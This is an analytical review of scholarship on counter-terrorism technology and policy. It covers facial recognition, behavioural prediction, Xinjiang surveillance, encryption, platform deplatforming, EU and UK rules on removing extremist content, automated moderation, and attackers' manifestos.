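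A court has upheld the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition, as the force reports in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. In November 2026 the government promised a law allowing police to use facial recognition only when they have reason to think wanted people may be nearby, and a watchdog that could seek an injunction against a force. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan but asks how necessity and proportionality will be measured under the law. Unless this is settled, police forces could treat any use they find helpful as proportionate.

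UN Security Council Resolution 2396, adopted in 2017, requires states to develop systems for collecting biometric data to identify terrorists, while respecting human rights law. In 2023 the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, warned that governments justify such technologies as exceptional and then use them routinely.

### Predicting what people will do

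A face match is either right or wrong, but Hardy is concerned with software that estimates what people might do. He argues that states which once mainly collected data have become "intelligence states" that model behaviour. Analysts use pattern-of-life analysis to reconstruct someone's routine from phone records, purchases and locations, and to notice departures from it. In activity-based intelligence, they look for actions that a model associates with a threat. Both methods can draw scrutiny to someone the police had never heard of. An agency that once needed a warrant to search that person's home or telephone records can now mine their data without the same obstacles.

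Hardy fears that states will stop distinguishing between thinking about a crime and committing one. He acknowledges that prediction was not feasible against terrorism in the 2000s, when agencies had little data on terrorists' behaviour and would have made many errors. He says much has changed since, but gives no error rates. Collecting more data about everybody adds few additional terrorists to learn from, and a suspicious routine fits far more people than a face does. The AI Act bans predictions that a person will commit a crime if those predictions are based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to support an assessment based on facts linked to a crime.

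Bad predictions can still be an effective means of control. Clarke describes the Chinese region of Xinjiang, where researchers estimate that the authorities have detained more than a million people, mostly Uyghurs, without trial in "re-education" camps since 2016. One database lists 135 attacks between 1992 and 2017, with 767 deaths, although 184 of those people died in riots in 2009 that Clarke does not consider terrorism. The government responded with "preventative" counter-terrorism, which aimed to remove the possibility of terrorism by changing the Uyghurs.

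Regulations in 2017 named 15 signs of extremism, including face veils and "irregular" beards. Officials later added another 60, including giving up smoking. Police in Urumqi, the regional capital, used a tool called the Anti-Terrorism Sword to search a phone for up to 53,000 banned files in under two minutes. They could also find out whether the phone's owner had installed WhatsApp or visited Kazakhstan, and used this information to decide whom to investigate or detain. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

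Xinjiang complicates the editors' question about efficacy, because software that finds people who have installed WhatsApp may work almost perfectly at a task that is itself unjust. The case also shows a weakness in restricting FRT to serious crime, because a government that defines ordinary religious practice as extremism can claim to obey the rule. Such a restriction protects people only where courts can reject the government's definition. Clarke notes that programmes against extremism elsewhere also try to intervene before a crime. Unlike the Chinese system, they do not use mass detention.

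### Encryption as a limit on the state

End-to-end encryption keeps some evidence out of the state's reach, because only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Miller and Bossomaier base the right to privacy on autonomy, a person's right to decide what to think and do and whom to let into their private life. If a state can watch all its citizens, they lose both their secrets and their power over it. But Miller and Bossomaier hold that the right to life generally outweighs privacy, so nobody has an absolute right to uncrackable encryption. They also reject a sharp contrast between privacy and security, since protecting personal data from thieves serves both.

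To communicate secretly, two people need a shared key, which they can create over a public channel by a method called Diffie–Hellman. Suppose they publicly agree on the numbers 47 and 5. One secretly picks 9, raises 5 to the ninth power, divides by 47 and sends the remainder, 40. The other does the same with 14 and sends 27. The first person then raises 27 to the ninth power and the second raises 40 to the fourteenth. When they divide by 47, both get a remainder of 34, which is their key. An eavesdropper sees 47, 5, 40 and 27 but not the secret numbers. If the numbers are hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method can recover the secret ones on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Miller and Bossomaier leave out the division in their example, so anyone could recover the secret number with an ordinary logarithm.

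Services such as WhatsApp discard message keys after use, so the companies have none to hand over. Police therefore try to break into the phone itself. After the 2015 San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14 people, Apple refused to help the FBI get around the limit of ten password attempts on one attacker's iPhone, and a third party eventually broke in. In 2020 European police read messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, apparently by putting spyware on the handsets. More than 700 arrests followed in Britain.

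Miller and Bossomaier suggest that hacking, combined with records of who contacted whom, might give police enough evidence without weakening encryption. But they hold that the state should not monitor a citizen without evidence against that citizen. The EncroChat hack fits this principle poorly, because the spyware probably came from the company's own servers and so could have reached users whom nobody suspected. Miller and Bossomaier also regard bulk collection of communication records as a threat to privacy. They explain the drawbacks of each method well but do not say which method a democracy should accept.

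Macnish finds that terrorists use encryption, but that most publicly known use by operatives involves two men, the al-Qaeda cleric Anwar al-Awlaki and the ISIS hacker Junaid Hussain. On the day of a 2015 shooting in Texas, a member of the attackers' group exchanged 109 encrypted messages with Hussain. There is no firm public evidence that terrorists used encrypted messages to plan a major attack, although encryption would hide such evidence.

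Macnish thinks that people usually give national security more weight than privacy, so he asks what privacy protects. He answers that it also protects security, because encryption keeps people safe from stalkers, thieves and their own governments. He concludes that the threat of terrorism outweighs the need for end-to-end encryption in a single democracy with a restrained and accountable government. But he thinks the need for encryption outweighs that threat for the world as a whole, because dissidents under totalitarian governments depend on it.

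Macnish's case against encryption in a single democracy is weaker than he acknowledges. He lists democracies that spied on Martin Luther King, environmental groups and Muslims, so few governments meet his condition. He also accepts that terrorists would move to other software if a state weakened the popular services, so the ban would bring little benefit to weigh against its harm. His global verdict is open to a different objection, because he starts from the state's duty to protect its own citizens and needs to explain why they should accept more risk for the sake of dissidents abroad.

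A later dispute in Britain involved the same distinction. In January 2025 the government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups from users anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers the next month. After American objections, the government reportedly issued a new order in September covering only British users. On Macnish's reasoning, the narrower order is easier to defend, but only if Apple can build access for Britain that other governments cannot demand and hackers cannot exploit.

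The EU's main dispute concerns a 2022 European Commission proposal to let authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to scan private messages for child abuse images. Member states dropped compulsory scanning from their negotiating position in November 2025 but kept voluntary scanning. Scanning messages before they are encrypted defeats the purpose of encryption, even though it doesn't break the encryption itself. The same software could look for terrorist material if a government changed the list of banned files.

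## Who should decide what extremist content is removed online

Companies already scan public platforms for banned files and usually choose what to ban. In *Who Should Regulate Extremist Content Online?*, Reed and Henschke ask who has the moral authority to make that choice. They leave aside how to define extremism and how to find it among billions of posts. People who agree that a post is vile may still disagree about whether a company, the police or a court should remove it.

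The law provides only some of the rules. Most countries forbid certain material, such as the propaganda of listed terrorist groups, but leave companies to apply the ban. Germany's Network Enforcement Act gave large platforms 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts, so their staff had to judge which posts were clearly illegal. Companies' terms of service also forbid much that the law allows, and police can use those terms to get posts removed. Europol, the EU's police agency, has an Internet Referral Unit that looks for extremist posts and tells companies which ones break their terms. The unit cannot order a removal, so the company decides. A lawful post can therefore be removed at a public authority's request without anyone having to show a court that it was illegal.

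### From ISIS to whole websites

In the mid-2010s, almost everyone wanted ISIS propaganda removed from social media, and the group's branded videos were easy to recognise. Facebook then began banning groups closer to ordinary politics. In March 2018 it removed Britain First, a far-right group whose page had two million likes, more than twice as many as the Labour Party's. It also acted against Golden Dawn, a Greek party with members in the national and European parliaments. GNET, the research arm of the technology industry's counter-terrorism forum, notes that far-right content is harder to regulate because far-right ideas have become so intertwined with mainstream parties.

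In September 2019 Facebook removed the pages of CasaPound, an Italian far-right group, for hate speech and incitement. An Italian court found that the ban conflicted with political pluralism and ordered Facebook to restore the group's page or pay €800 for each day of delay. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook, Twitter and other platforms suspended Donald Trump, who was still president.

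Some companies went further and acted against whole websites. This is also deplatforming, the removal of a person, group or site from the online services it needs to reach an audience. After white supremacist violence in Charlottesville in 2017, GoDaddy and then Google cancelled the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer's web address. Cloudflare, which protects websites from floods of traffic meant to knock them offline, stopped serving the site too. In 2019 Cloudflare also dropped 8chan, a message board linked to three mass shootings that year, though it returned three months later as 8kun. In January 2021 Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, from their app stores. Amazon then stopped hosting Parler, which took it offline.

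Reed and Henschke call this a slippery slope. They accept that such an argument works only if the slide is happening and leads somewhere morally troubling. The dates fit a slide poorly, because Daily Stormer lost its services seven months before Facebook banned Britain First. Companies therefore did not move steadily from banning terrorists to banning political groups and then whole sites. The argument also requires that earlier bans made later ones easier. This is plausible, since the campaign against ISIS left platforms with staff and software to enforce bans, but most of the later bans had their own trigger, often a killing.

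Some decisions were later reversed. Twitter restored Trump's account in November 2022, after its new owner, Elon Musk, held an online poll, and Facebook followed early in 2023. In December 2022, a Rome court reversed CasaPound's earlier victory, ruling that Facebook had been entitled to remove the group.

Reed and Henschke object that private companies decided on the bans, not that any particular ban was wrong. But companies also made the decision about ISIS, when few people minded, and have since used the same power against people with far more supporters. Musk's poll is better evidence for the chapter's concern than most of the bans, since it shows that one man could reverse a decision about a former president within days.

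### Why the companies' power is a problem

A government can base its authority over speech on a social contract, in which citizens give up some freedom in exchange for the state's protection. Companies have no such contract, but Reed and Henschke suggest that a company's moral standing rests partly on a social licence, meaning society's continuing acceptance of what the company does. A company keeps this licence by taking responsibility for the harm it causes and responding to the people affected.

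They admit that it is unclear who counts as society. If half a country wants a politician banned and the other half thinks he speaks for them, the licence doesn't settle whether to ban him. The idea is easier to apply to a mine, because its neighbours can be identified. Facebook's users live almost everywhere, and many stay because their friends are there, which doesn't mean they consent to its rules on speech.

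A few companies also hold most of the power to decide what is removed. If there were many large platforms, a banned group could move to another. Voters can't replace the head of Facebook as they can a government. Because most of these companies are American, someone in Fiji has even less influence over them than someone in the United States.

The companies also share their judgements about what counts as terrorist content. In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members pool digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos in a database. Members can block uploads that match. They don't have to use the database, but one company's mistake can spread to others. Reed and Henschke cite the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who warns that such bodies let powerful companies set standards for smaller ones.

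Finally, each company writes its rules, enforces them and hears the appeals. Facebook responded to this problem by creating an Oversight Board that reviews selected decisions. Reed and Henschke question how independent it can be, and point out that a start-up could not afford one. But they misreport its best-known case, writing that the board kept Trump off Facebook until 2023. In May 2021 the board upheld his suspension but criticised Facebook for making it indefinite, a penalty not found in the company's rules. Facebook itself then set the suspension at two years. The board had held the company to its own rules, as a court might, but it could not write them.

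### Private firm, publisher or utility

Reed and Henschke argue that a company's duties depend partly on what kind of institution it is. An ordinary private firm must obey the law and may otherwise choose its customers. On this view, Amazon had no duty either to act against lawful posts on Parler or to keep hosting them.

A publisher is responsible for what it prints. If Parler were a publisher, courts could hold it liable for its users' posts, and it would have to check them. American law has largely protected platforms from such liability since 1996, and social media developed under that protection.

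A utility usually has to serve everyone. An electricity company cannot cut off a household because of its opinions, so if web hosting is a utility, Amazon had a strong reason to keep Parler online. But Reed and Henschke also think a utility must protect its users, which could justify removing extremist content. They do not say which duty should come first, although the two conflicted in Parler's case.

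Reed and Henschke favour different duties for different services. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whose work they discuss, thinks infrastructure companies such as Cloudflare should not regulate content. Reed and Henschke would still expect these companies to act against child abuse images and banned terrorist groups.

Proportionality is another reason for infrastructure companies to show restraint. Facebook can delete a single post, but when Cloudflare stops protecting a site, it also harms everyone who uses the site lawfully. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, also warned that anyone offended by an unprotected site can attack it, which lets vigilantes police the internet. Infrastructure companies should therefore act only as a last resort, after a site's owners have refused to remove illegal material. Amazon said that Parler had repeatedly broken its rules, but Amazon also decided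 for itself whether that accusation was true.

### Co-regulation in practice

Reed and Henschke propose co-regulation, in which public authorities and companies make and apply the rules together and limit each other's power. Governments could supply the democratic accountability that companies lack, and companies the speed and technical knowledge. But they do not explain how this would work, and they warn that close cooperation might make the existing problems worse. Europol's referrals illustrate the danger, because the police request a removal but the company makes the decision, so each can hold the other responsible.

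The EU now has a system that resembles co-regulation. Under a regulation adopted in 2021, national authorities can order a company to remove terrorist content within an hour. Companies and users may challenge an order in the courts of the country that issued it, as *Regulating online terrorist content* explains.

EU authorities ask platforms to remove terrorist content far more often than they order them to. The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) reports that member states issued just over 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026 and made almost 190,000 referrals for voluntary removal. Irish police issued only one order in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

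These figures support the chapter's concern about informal removals, but they do not prove abuse, because they do not separate lawful posts from illegal ones. A referral may be a sensible way to deal with an obvious execution video. But the authority making it does not have to defend a legal order, and the company has good reason to comply if it knows an order could follow.

Even the orders receive little scrutiny. In an early review, the European Commission knew of no legal challenge to them. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) identifies practical obstacles to seeking a remedy and limited incentives to try, so the lack of challenges may not mean that the authorities made no mistakes. Few people would go to court in another country to recover one post. In its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026, the Commission promised to consider revising the regulation. It also promised to strengthen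 voluntary cooperation with platforms, which would expand the part of the system with the fewest legal checks.

The EU's Digital Services Act offers users more protection. Platforms must give reasons for removing a post and hear complaints, and users can take a dispute to a certified body outside the company. The Commission enforces the Act against services that reach a tenth of the EU's population each month, and national authorities supervise smaller ones (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

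In November 2026 the Commission made promises by Meta, Facebook's parent company, legally binding. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), Meta will separate reports of illegal content from reports of breaches of its own terms, and will let users who appeal explain their case and attach evidence. Separating the reports should make it clearer whether a user's complaint rests on the law or on the company's rules, although it would not stop the police from relying on those rules.

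Companies have also signed an EU code on illegal hate speech, which is closer to what Reed and Henschke have in mind. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published TikTok's assessment under Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* gives TikTok's removal rates as 83.8 per cent for reports through designated channels and 67.7 per cent for reports through ordinary ones. TikTok may be giving better treatment to people who use the designated channels, but they may also have reported clearer cases.

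Britain's Online Safety Act leaves more to companies' judgement. Since March 2025, platforms have had to remove terrorist content quickly once they know about it, and they must decide whether there are "reasonable grounds to infer" that a post is illegal. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. The Act also requires platforms to consider freedom of expression, but the threat of a large fine encourages them to remove doubtful posts.

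### Software that removes posts

The chapter leaves automated detection to an earlier article, *Toward an Ethical Framework for Countering Extremist Propaganda Online* (2021), in which Henschke and Reed examine five responses to propaganda: removing or hiding it, directing people who search for it to opposing videos, publishing counter-messages, talking to extremists one to one, and teaching media literacy. They judge each response by its effectiveness, its transparency, its effects on free speech and privacy, and the moral authority of whoever decides.

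They would allow removal when a post shows significant disrespect for individuals, is likely to cause significant harm, or belongs to a persistent pattern of extremist behaviour. They do not consider extremism alone sufficient grounds. They admit that much of their argument depends on the word "significant" and that they have not defined it.

Henschke and Reed take seriously the view that important moral decisions require someone capable of moral judgement, whereas if only results mattered, software should decide whenever it is more accurate than people. They describe a compromise in which software flags posts and a person decides whether to remove them. Moderation can go wrong, as when Twitter suspended a user for threatening to kill a mosquito, so people whose posts are removed should be able to find out why and contest the decision.

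A large company can afford human review of terrorist content. According to the article, Facebook removed or labelled 1.9 million pieces of extremist content in the first quarter of 2018, 99 per cent of which it had found itself. About 60 full-time reviewers could check that many pieces in a quarter if each took a minute. A reviewer can judge a beheading video in that time but may need longer for a speech that might be satire.

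Mistakes become a bigger problem when software enforces all of a company's rules. In January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its recent removals may have been mistakes. It stopped searching automatically for less serious breaches but continued to search for terrorism. It also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. These changes may have restored much lawful speech, but Meta made them without a vote or a court ruling, as it had made its earlier rules.

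Fingerprinting lets a person judge a video once and software block the copies. Facebook's software missed the live broadcast of the Christchurch attack, but in the next 24 hours the company blocked 1.2 million copies as people tried to upload them. But a fingerprint cannot show why someone is posting a file. A video that attracts recruits may also help convict the killers, and human rights groups have complained to the industry's forum about the removal of evidence of war crimes.

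Generative AI makes fingerprinting less useful, because a propagandist can keep producing new versions that match no known file. By late 2023, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps platforms find extremist material, had collected more than 5,000 AI-generated items. Platforms will have to rely more on software that interprets new posts, and its decisions are harder to explain when users appeal.

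Chatbots raise a different problem because, if one writes propaganda in a private conversation, there may be no public post to remove. Regulators must therefore look at what the company allows the chatbot to write. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Gesetz über digitale Dienste*, 2026).

### Attackers' manifestos

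Lucas and Baldino study the manifestos that some attackers post before they kill. They treat a manifesto as the script of a performance in which the attack is the final act. They look at what the writer believes and at how he tells his story through the events he selects, the people he casts as enemies, and the way he makes himself the hero.

Lucas and Baldino look for five themes in the Christchurch attacker's manifesto: a warrior persona, anger at injustice, experience of rejection or isolation, a search for meaning, and a black-and-white view of the world. The attacker wrote nothing about being rejected or isolated. Lucas and Baldino suggest that admitting to it would have undermined his heroic image, or that he did not realise how it had affected him. Either may be true, but the manifesto cannot be used to test the theory if a theme counts as important whether or not it appears.

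The chapter also lacks a comparison with people who share these experiences and never attack anyone. Lucas and Baldino concede that such experiences are common, and they do not claim to predict who will become a terrorist. They hope instead to guide policy on the social conditions that make violence attractive.

The book also discusses proposals to deny attackers fame by having journalists leave out killers' names and pictures but report everything else in detail. Several mass shooters said or implied that they wanted to be famous, which supports the idea but does not show how many attacks it would prevent. Attackers who can broadcast their own crimes also need newspapers less. Still, the public loses little without the names and pictures, and an editor who withholds them decides for only one newspaper.

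New Zealand went much further in March 2019, when it made it a crime to possess or share the Christchurch manifesto. Lucas and Baldino quote one critic, Stephen Franks, who thought suppressing such material was more dangerous than trusting people to recognise evil or madness. The ban could also have prevented research like theirs, but New Zealand let scholars and journalists apply for exemptions. In 2021 the industry's forum announced it would add manifestos to its shared database, so a historian who wants to post one for study may need a platform's permission instead of a public censor's.
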